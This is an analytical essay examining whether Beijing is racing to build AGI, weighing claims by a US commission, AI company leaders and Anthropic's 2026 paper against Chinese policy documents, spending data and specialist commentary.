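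Lovely found that the report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States build it. Chapter 3 supports his finding, since its AI analysis runs to about 26 pages and never uses the term. The introduction to the summary volume doesn't use it either. There, the commissioners list AI among the sectors in which Beijing wants global dominance, alongside aviation, batteries, robotics and both advanced and older chips. Lovely asked Helberg for comment and reported no reply. He questioned why a document of that size left out solid evidence that China was racing, if Helberg had it, but he did not claim to know that China wasn't.

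He wrote that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but Chapter 3 alone has 626 endnotes. The numbering restarts with each chapter, so he may have mistaken the last number in one chapter for the total. The error does not affect his finding about AGI.

The evidence should have come from the commission's hearing on current and emerging technologies on 1 February 2024, whose witnesses the chapter often cites. Ngor Luong of CSET, who with two colleagues had found that most of Beijing's state investment funds fall short of their goals, described how Beijing pays for research. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation explained how generative AI could make Chinese propaganda cheaper and more convincing, and Jacob Stokes discussed the military. The commissioners cite none of them on AGI or on whether Beijing wants it.

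The same chapter treats quantum technology much more thoroughly than AGI. The commissioners consider how soon it will matter, citing a Pentagon advisory board's estimate that quantum sensors will be useful between 2024 and 2029 and the view of Edward Parker, a RAND physicist, that code-breaking quantum computers are unlikely before 2030. They also count Chinese start-ups and compare government budgets. For AGI, they give no forecast, no comparison of Chinese and American programmes and no account of what a country would gain by developing it first. Yet AGI is the subject of their first recommendation, while the quantum proposals are not among the ten they rank as most important.

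The commissioners may have had evidence they could not publish. They received classified briefings and write that some of what they learn goes into a classified annex. The examples they give of briefing topics include Taiwan, Hong Kong, European views of China and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. Secret evidence would explain the gap in the public report, but not why the commissioners left out even a statement of the kind intelligence agencies routinely publish, which gives a judgement and their confidence in it without the source.

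### Does a careless report mean a wrong one?

Obsolete also lists technical mistakes, three of which appear in the chapter. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, call OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and write that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text". They also add up the overseas data-centre clusters of three Chinese cloud companies, 33, 28 and 22, and get 81 instead of 83. Lovely thinks such errors reveal a worrying lack of technical knowledge in a report meant to guide national policy, and he compares the episode to the false "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

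One reader replied to Lovely that the errors he criticised were beside the point, because a person can understand very little of how AI works and still see correctly that AGI would matter enormously. The reader also objected that Lovely had criticised the commission for offering no references but had offered few of his own, relying most on the State Council's 2017 plan. Lovely had pointed out that the plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 would not amount to global dominance. But an industrial target set before ChatGPT is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024.

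Both objections are fair. The errors are a reason to distrust what the commission says about models and software, but they have no bearing on whether Beijing wants AGI. The reader still agreed with Lovely on the main question, that China had probably not been racing up to then, and thought it might be deciding whether to start, partly because of how hostile the United States appeared.

Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing evidence against the claim. That depends on whether the commission looked, and nothing in the chapter suggests that the commissioners asked a witness about it or had their staff research it. But Helberg, one of the commissioners, believed the claim strongly enough to give it to a news agency on the day of publication. He had good reason to want a citation for it in the report, and there isn't one. Its absence counts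 modestly against the claim, and rather more against Helberg's confidence in it.

Lovely's article also reproduces a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about the physicist Steve Hsu's meetings with investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. By Gwern's account, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an AI arms race. People he met were quietly confident that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and then win on cost, much as the carmaker BYD had done against Tesla. This is hearsay that Hsu passed to Gwern, and people may not tell a visiting American about a secret programme. It is somewhat more credible because Hsu had spent years predicting that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious wish to find China holding back.

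Gwern also took up the commission's analogy to the Manhattan Project, which began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. By the time the Americans had one, it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and the American success gave other countries a reason to start their own. The commissioners themselves trace China's drive for technology to a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers, and their first example is Project 596, the national programme that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. If they are right about that fear, a publicly funded American race for AGI, named after the Manhattan Project, is the kind of thing that would prompt China to start the programme for which they had given no evidence.

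## How did AI company leaders describe Beijing's aims?

Company executives wrote in detail about what a government could do with powerful AI but said little about what the Party wants, because they knew the technology far better than the commissioners did but had less help with China. The commissioners had professional analysts and expert witnesses.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an early example in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation. He wrote, as quoted by Transformer, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He would presumably fear this outcome whether the Party had planned it or merely profited from American delay, but readers can easily mistake an outcome an author fears for one a rival is pursuing.

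Amodei made his most direct public case about China in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 6 January 2025. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) urged the incoming administration to close the gaps in the chip controls. The table compares their claims with those in the other company texts.

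| Text | What Beijing wants | What it could do with powerful AI | Support for the claim about what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's op-ed, July 2024 | To lead the world in AI by 2030 | Make foreign companies share user data, build new cyberweapons, hold on to power | A Chinese target date, and a remark by Vladimir Putin |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Nothing specific to China | Autocracies could improve their propaganda and surveillance and overpower democracies | None offered |
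| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | To catch up, and to get round American chip controls | Surpass the United States economically and militarily | Conduct: shell companies that set up data centres abroad |
| Scale AI's letter, January 2025 | To win an "AI war", by implication | Pull ahead of the United States | A spending comparison without a source |
| Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | No specific aim | Take a commanding lead in "everything" | Past conduct, without a source |
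| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | To overtake the United States by 2030 | Compel companies such as DeepSeek to serve it | Nothing stated |

Amodei and Pottinger make the best-supported claim about what Beijing wants, because they cite actions. Shell companies set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips, and Chinese developers trained models there. This shows that somebody in China badly wanted the chips. The op-ed attributes the evasion to "China", but a company training a chatbot has its own commercial reasons to get round a ban.

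Ma reports that Altman quoted Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", but Putin was giving his own view and does not speak for Beijing. The 2030 date does come from Chinese policy, but the rest of Altman's case is about what "authoritarian governments the world over" might do if they led in AI.

### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for any country that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He credited this "entente strategy" to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation.

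Amodei's strategy does not depend on any claim about Chinese plans. In his pages on peace and governance, he names China only once, when he recalls that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to liberalise it. He is much more explicit about what democracies should want. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the Soviet collapse that year, and for AI tools that would help dissidents everywhere weaken repressive governments. Transformer overstates this a little when it reports that authoritarian countries would have to become liberal democracies, because the bargain Amodei describes asks them to give up competing with democracies. But a Chinese official who read those pages could reasonably conclude that a leading American AI company wanted one-party rule to end, and might push for faster Chinese AI development as a result.

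In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark called the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to US national security interests. He reported that some people privately call it "crush China".

### From what Beijing could do to what it wants

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. American companies would have those chips, but it was unclear whether Chinese companies would. If they did, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries running what he called countries of geniuses in a data centre. He thought China could then put more talent, money and attention into military uses and, helped by its industrial base, might take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies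 might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

Nearly all of this is about ability rather than intent. Amodei turns to the Chinese government's character only in his last paragraph, where he writes that it has violated human rights, behaved aggressively abroad and "will be far more unfettered" if it matches the United States in AI. The record is real, and his prediction may be right. But he gives no evidence that Beijing plans to use AI to dominate everyone else, though a reader who has just finished his account of the bipolar world could easily think he had.

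In 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, a reporter objected that OpenAI had already partnered with the American defence company Anduril, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for military contracts. So a government's interest in military AI doesn't by itself prove that it wants to dominate the world. The objection is weaker against Amodei's point that China could do more than the United States with equally good AI.

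A few days later, in a *ChinaTalk* interview with the podcast host Schneider (2025), Amodei said that by default the two countries were "going to race to build" AI "as fast as they can." He reasoned that they are long-standing adversaries, that the technology has enormous economic and military value, and that nothing like a common law binds them both. In support, he mentioned Beijing's apparent lack of interest in safety talks and its mixed record on commitments. He also called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

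Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei infers from the size of the prize that Beijing will race. This assumes that Chinese leaders see AI as he does. He works among people who take the power of AI for granted, but he gives Schneider no evidence that the Politburo does. Large states usually want the weapons their rivals have, and China built its own atomic bomb, so a serious Chinese effort in military AI is likely. But this incentive is little evidence that Beijing is sprinting to build a "country of geniuses" by 2027.

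OpenAI made a similar jump when it described Chinese AI as "CCP-built". It argued in the same submission that Chinese law requires companies to hand over user data on request, and that the Party could compel DeepSeek to do harm. The Party's power over a company does not mean that the Party built the company's products, though it is a sensible reason for an electricity company not to build its control systems on DeepSeek's models. Amodei had described DeepSeek more accurately six weeks earlier as "beholden". The other claims that reporters picked out of the submission were also about ability. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* led with the company's view that authoritarian rule puts China in a unique position to expand its energy supply and gather data.

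Amodei could defend export controls without any claim about what Beijing wants. If AI will soon be able to design weapons, the United States has reason to keep the best chips from any unfriendly government, whatever its current plans. He says in a footnote that his goal is to prevent military dominance, not to deny China better medicine or a higher quality of life. But an argument based on capability cannot show whether Beijing would accept mutual limits. Amodei's prediction of a race by default depends on the answer to that question, and he offers little evidence for one.

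### What the authors stood to gain

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's May 2026 investigation describes what the companies wanted to get done.

Some of these leaders wanted government contracts. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022, and Wang ended his letter to Trump with "Scale stands ready to be a partner". The Japan Times reported that in April 2025 he asked Congress to set up a "national AI data reserve", an obvious opportunity for Scale, which supplies AI data. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, advises the chief executive of Palantir, which won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

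Other company leaders wanted fewer rules. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that the company invoked the rivalry in every policy proposal, including those on copyright. Sherwood News quoted a sentence in which OpenAI asked for protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In *OpenAI #11*, the AI commentator thezvi wrote that an unkind person would call much of the submission "corporate jingoistic propaganda". Andreessen's firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that it believes would help China.

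Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about whether tighter export controls would help America beat China, and each company's position suits its business. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which would lose sales, calls them "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Aschenbrenner had no company to promote when he wrote *Situational Awareness*, but he started a hedge fund soon afterwards. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, the industries his essay said the United States needed to expand.

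In the earliest case, Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project," a claim one of them later dismissed as a sales pitch. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, adds that he told them OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. His need for money doesn't show whether the project existed, because he would have wanted it either way.

Altman's case shows how a motive affects the weight of a claim. If an author would make a claim whether or not it was true, his making it is almost no evidence either way. Readers have to judge the claim by other evidence, and should look harder than usual for evidence the author left out. But his motive does not count against a procurement contract or a government document that he cites. Interests can also follow from beliefs, since a person who sincerely expected *Situational Awareness* to come true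 would buy shares in chip and power companies.

The same test applies to Transformer. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the research centres that shaped American chip policy. The investigation also draws on a paper that its author and editor are writing with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". They too are arguing for a position, though Transformer accepts that some race advocates are sincere.

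### Anthropic's 2026 paper

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), released on 14 May, gives the most detailed company account of the Party. It describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done too little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. In that world, Chinese companies sell cheap AI services across the developing world, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has broken into critical infrastructure in most countries.

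The paper has more evidence about the Party than the earlier company texts, especially on these points:

- Military procurement. The PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that PLA strategists see "intelligentization", their term for rebuilding the armed forces around AI, as the way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.
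- Xinjiang. State security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. Anthropic also writes that China's exports of such technology have helped autocrats elsewhere.
- Beijing's spending. The government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Two of its main chip programmes began years before the American export controls.

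The military material is the most useful addition because it concerns an aim abroad. An army that hopes to surpass the American one is a serious matter for Taiwan and the United States, although many armies would like to be the strongest and strategists do not set national policy. The Xinjiang evidence, like Aschenbrenner's, mostly concerns rule at home. The spending figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Transformer puts American companies' data centre spending in the hundreds of billions. Beijing's tens of billions look more like industrial policy than emergency spending.

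Anthropic also became more careful about the word "race", writing that it wrongly suggests a finish line. It described a continuing contest over model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It acknowledged, as critics of race advocacy had been saying, that Beijing's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to spreading AI through the economy and the state.

Other claims rest on assumption. Anthropic writes that the Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power", and the support it gives in the next sentence is the spending. It explains that it focuses on the Party as the regime "most able" to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, which openly makes ability the test. It assumes that an army could put a new AI capability into the field within weeks. It also supposes that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its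 own Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws, the Party would have had first access and could have used it against American infrastructure. And it expects Beijing to cooperate more readily on safety when it is far behind, although a government that feels cornered might do the opposite. (Its figures on how few Chinese labs publish safety tests concern a different charge, carelessness.)

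### Ding's seven objections

About two weeks after the paper came out, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, replied in his newsletter with ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and picked out seven assumptions:

1. *Transformative AI will arrive in two years, so the contest will be decided in that time.* Ding thinks the predicted date keeps slipping. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, the costs of chip controls matter more, because they may push China to build its own chip industry.
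2. *Armies will be able to use new AI almost at once.* Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He notes that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine.
3. *If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, China will put them to better use.* Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, Ding answers, and his research finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.
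4. *The only possible futures are democratic AI and authoritarian AI.* Ding worries about surveillance too, but he doubts that Chinese technology will make other countries authoritarian, just as the internet failed to make China democratic. American and Chinese AI are also mixed together already. The American company Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.
5. *The Party would have had first access to a Chinese Mythos.* Ding grants this "some validity", because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities that might apply to AI labs. He adds that the rules are vague and that Chinese researchers still contribute to vulnerability disclosures.
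6. *Chinese labs depend on copying American models.* Ding warns that Anthropic's broad language about copying could hurt American developers, and recalls that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books.
7. *A close race makes developers less responsible.* He cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors can make matters better or worse, depending on how capable the teams are.

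His objections to the second and third assumptions are the strongest because they rest on historical research and answer Amodei's January 2025 claim that China could take the lead even if the two countries had equally good AI. But history may be a poor guide to hacking, since a cyber unit that already breaks into foreign networks would not need decades of reorganisation to use a better tool for finding flaws.

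Ding's point about the date is weaker, because the two predictions are compatible. In January 2025 Amodei expected very powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's 2026 paper expects it to have arrived by 2028. In his answer on copying, Ding doesn't address whether Chinese labs depend on it, and Anthropic could be right about that even if it is hypocritical about intellectual property.

None of the seven assumptions is mainly about what the Party wants. Ding disputes how quickly AI will arrive, how fast armies and companies will absorb it, and how well China would use it. He does not challenge Anthropic's evidence on Xinjiang and military procurement. His criticism still matters to judgements about Beijing because Anthropic relies heavily on what the Party could do. A Chinese model close to the frontier is less alarming if China would be slow to turn it into military power, whatever the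 Party intends.

One reader thanked Ding for adding nuance to the industry's account of China. Another, who admired his book on technology and great powers, replied that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in AI over a short time, and was dismissive of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ding had raised that possibility and answered it by citing a three-person team at OpenAI that built a product entirely from AI-written code and, for a while, spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. The reader has a point, because better systems might soon do the cleaning up as well. But they disagree about the pace of AI progress, which expertise on China can't settle.

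Ding was also surprised that the paper had caused so little debate, and said that many of the people best placed to criticise it now work for Anthropic or hope to. Several are former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy. This doesn't make the paper wrong, but it is a reason to look for critics with no ties to the company.

### The Chinese state press

The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded on 10 June 2026 with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The article accused Anthropic of trying to make itself look superior, weaken its competitors and win sales abroad. It cited an analysis by the benchmarking company Morph, which found that generating 50 million tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) costs two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with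 DeepSeek's. It also noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts on salaries of up to $295,000.

The price comparison is relevant because a company that charges so much more than its Chinese rivals has a lot to gain from restrictions on them. But the reporters explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals and did not mention Xinjiang, the PLA's purchases or what the Party wants from AI. A state newspaper also has its own interest in looser American controls.

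Anthropic is also inconsistent about motives. It suggests that Chinese officials and state media who call export controls futile are probably trying to influence American policymakers. Yet it accepts Chinese technology executives' complaints that a chip shortage is holding them back, although they have an equally obvious reason to want the controls lifted.

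## Does the Chinese record show a bid for dominance through AGI?

Chinese leaders have publicly stated their aims for AI many times. The State Council has issued plans, and the state news agency Xinhua has summarised Xi Jinping's remarks on AI to the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen people. In March 2026 the national legislature adopted a five-year plan that gives AI a prominent place. The company leaders who warned about Beijing's intentions quoted almost none of this material.

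The charge that Beijing is bent on dominance combines four claims:

1. It wants China to lead the world's AI industry.
2. It wants AI for its armed forces.
3. It is racing to build AGI or superintelligence, as the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters.
4. It would use a lead in AI to dominate other states.

A government could want to lead the AI industry and arm its soldiers with AI without having any interest in AGI. A government could also race to AGI only because it feared falling behind.

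### Leading the AI industry

The 2030 date in Altman's op-ed and OpenAI's submission comes from the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists, the plan calls for China's AI theories, technologies and applications to reach world-leading levels by 2030, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The State Council's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), gives only "a global innovation center". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", which probably explains the difference.

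Other passages favour the stronger reading. They call for China to build a "first-mover advantage" and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology, and they acknowledge that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. OpenAI's sentence about a Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" is therefore a fair summary of the industrial goal, while the USCC's paraphrase, "a leader", is if anything too mild.

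The plan also sets targets for the size of the industry. The table converts them at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by China Daily's 2026 explainer *15th Five-Year Plan*.

| Target year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | 5 trillion yuan ($735 billion) |
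| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan ($147 billion) | 10 trillion yuan ($1.47 trillion) |

The State Council made almost the same conversion in 2017, giving $147.8 billion for a trillion yuan. In Obsolete, Lovely put the 2030 core target at about $190 billion "in today's dollars", which looks like the 2017 figure adjusted for American inflation. He compared it with the data company Statista's forecasts for the AI market in 2030, which were $827 billion worldwide, $224 billion in the United States and $155 billion in China. At $147 billion, the target is slightly below the Chinese forecast and about two-thirds of the American one, which helps his argument that the plan describes ordinary industrial growth. But he left out the target for related industries, which is larger than Statista's forecast for the whole world. The State Council was presumably counting many products that merely contain AI, so that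 target and Statista's forecast aren't comparable.

China Daily reports that in the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, planners also expect AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan. If they define those industries as they did before, they did not raise their target after ChatGPT's release.

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions an expert lectures the leaders and then Xi speaks. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu as saying that the sessions also send signals to lower officials. In 2018 Xi's main reason for wanting AI was economic. According to China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018), he said that the economy was moving from rapid growth to high-quality development and urgently needed new technology.

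By 2025 Xi Jinping sounded more competitive. According to Xinhua's summary of his remarks, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he spoke of seizing a critical moment to "win superiority in the field of AI". To achieve this, he wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, and chips and foundational software that China controls itself. He also wanted companies to lead innovation and AI to spread through industry. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, still found his remarks very consistent with the government's approach since 2018.

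The government's confidence has grown too. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in it, says that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still saw themselves as catching up and did not want to be too far behind the United States.

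### AI for the armed forces

Defence appears throughout the 2017 plan, under which AI was to become part of the economy, society and national defence, and military and civilian researchers were to use each other's results. But the plan also uses "intelligentization" for factories and public services, so the word does not always refer to war in Chinese documents.

Chinese military writing describes modernisation in three stages. An army first mechanises, then connects its forces through information networks, and most recently builds AI into them. The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and listed AI beside quantum information, big data and cloud computing. It also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanising, and warned that China risked technological surprise and a growing gap with stronger militaries.

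Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan gives priority to the PLA's shift to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. Together with the contracts the USCC cited and the purchases Anthropic described, this is strong evidence that Beijing wants AI for war. Taiwan and its partners have good reason to worry about it.

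But drones, sensors and networks do not require AGI. The concern in the white paper about falling behind also seems more typical of a military that feels weaker than its rivals than of one that expects to rule them. The military documents therefore provide little evidence about a race to AGI.

### What "general AI" means in Chinese

Translators often render the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as "AGI". Transformer notes that a more direct translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that rivals people.

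The USCC has since published a staff paper that draws the same distinction, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Ngor Luong, who wrote it, testified to the commission in 2024 as a CSET analyst and now works for it. She explains that "general AI" in Chinese documents means broadly capable AI and does not equate such systems with human intelligence, although they may match people in some or all areas. Chinese policy on general AI, she writes, focuses on goals such as raising productivity in manufacturing. By contrast, the commission's 2024 definition of AGI refers to systems that surpass the sharpest human minds.

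China's 15th Five-Year Plan tells officials to encourage innovation in several kinds of AI, including AI agents and "embodied" AI, which works through robots. It then tells them to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Politburo had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out.

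The forum post complains that the drafters gave less than half a sentence of a 140-page document to the most important invention in history, and suggests that they do not understand it. The drafters may instead understand it but not expect it soon, or prefer not to say more in public. Transformer interprets the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any one approach.

A reader who takes *tongyong rengong zhineng* to mean superintelligence will probably overstate the plan. Officials may use the term for better factory software, but executives may also use it for an AI that rivals the human mind, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI.

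### The case that Beijing is not racing to AGI

The government's instructions to its officials focus mainly on using AI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which never mentions AGI, sets targets for putting AI into science, industry, public services and government. Luong says the initiative made widespread adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI policy. China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals".

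The 15th Five-Year Plan continues this policy. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, finds that the plan puts the broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also sees broad use as a main theme, but she writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology". If she is right, the comparison with electricity understates how much Chinese leaders expect from AI.

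The government's conduct largely matches its documents. Transformer reports that it has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to reach AGI on the American model would need. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 Politburo session that the government has tried to improve access to computing power and data across the country rather than put key resources behind a few chosen companies. She thinks Beijing sees a contest it can win through adoption.

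American companies also spend far more on AI. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Bank of America put Chinese AI investment that year at up to $98 billion, so the American companies spent between about three and a half and nearly nine times as much. Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese spending to stay flat in 2026 while the four American companies spent more than $400 billion, and the four have since raised their plans well above that.

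The gap is wider for individual models. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times the approximately 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. These were the largest American and Chinese training runs that Luong found in public data for 2025.

### Choice or necessity?

Chinese companies might spend less because they have fewer advanced chips, in which case their spending is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with more chips. Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, gives both explanations in Transformer. She thinks betting everything on scale would make no sense for labs with fewer chips and less capital, and that diffusion suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data.

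If China is focusing on spreading AI through its economy only because it lacks better chips, getting those chips could lead it to race. Beijing's reported reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips in late 2025 is some evidence that it cared more about self-reliance than about speed. But a government planning for a long contest might make the same choice, so this reluctance doesn't show that China has given up on the most advanced AI.

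Xi's April 2025 speech can also support either view. He spoke of using a "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", in CSET's translation, which a reader could take as a call for a Manhattan Project. Loke takes it to mean that the state supplies organisation and resources while companies make the breakthroughs. Xi's call for a company-led innovation system supports her reading.

The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about the speech. Helen Toner of CSET noted that Xinhua's summary did not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence, and that the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, thought the leadership feared falling behind and had come to believe that Washington intended to race to AGI and use it against China. For Xi and the Politburo, he wrote, it was "game on for AI supremacy".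 Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute rejected the idea that the Party would block AGI because it could not control the technology. She thinks officials are "tacitly supportive" as long as AGI is useful to the economy and reasonably safe.

They can all be right, because a government may fear American AI, welcome whatever its own companies build and still decline to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a sprint. Toner's point is strong evidence about the Party's public priorities in April 2025, but as she says, it may only reflect what the Party wants outsiders to see. Costigan's evidence is weaker because she relies on Xi's phrase about a "paradigm shift", which referred to how scientists do research, not to a new kind of AI.

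### The case for a state interest in AGI

Other analysts think this debate focuses too much on the American route to AGI, which is to train ever larger language models on ever more computing power. In the July 2022 report *China's Advanced AI Research*, William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argue that the Chinese state is seriously interested in reaching general AI by other routes. Luong relies on the same report for her modest definition of the Chinese term, so the two views overlap more than the labels suggest.

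The 2017 plan gives Hannas some support. Its drafters described "human-like intelligence", inspired by brain research, as a field awaiting action. They gave priority to basic research that might transform AI and wanted major breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence by 2030. The planners' interests have not changed much since. Arcesati expects them to bet heavily on robots, humanoids and brain-computer technology over the next five years.

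Some of China's leading scientists also doubt the American approach to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that AGI must be able to act in the physical world, Transformer reports. An official who agreed with them could want AGI and still see no reason to build a giant data centre.

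This weakens the argument from computing power. Transformer says the state would have to centralise computing power to develop AGI "as defined by Silicon Valley". Given that qualification, the absence of a huge state cluster is good evidence that Beijing isn't copying OpenAI, but poor evidence that it has no interest in AGI.

But a government can be interested in AGI without racing to build it, just as governments have funded nuclear fusion research for decades. A plan that "explores" several paths does not imply a deadline. Hannas's view would support Helberg's claim only if there were evidence of urgency, such as a sudden jump in funding or a target date for AGI. The 2017 plan sets dates, but for the AI industry as a whole.

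### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, makes the most direct case against Helberg's claim in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He examines the strongest version of the race, a contest for a decisive strategic advantage.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point become capable enough to make a lead permanent. But he disputes the claim that China is already competing for such a lead. He concludes that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and he fears that it could become self-fulfilling.

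In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely agree. They see none of the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They find that, "at any rate in public", China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite an essay by Triolo, so his "game on for AI supremacy" probably refers to a broader contest over technology.

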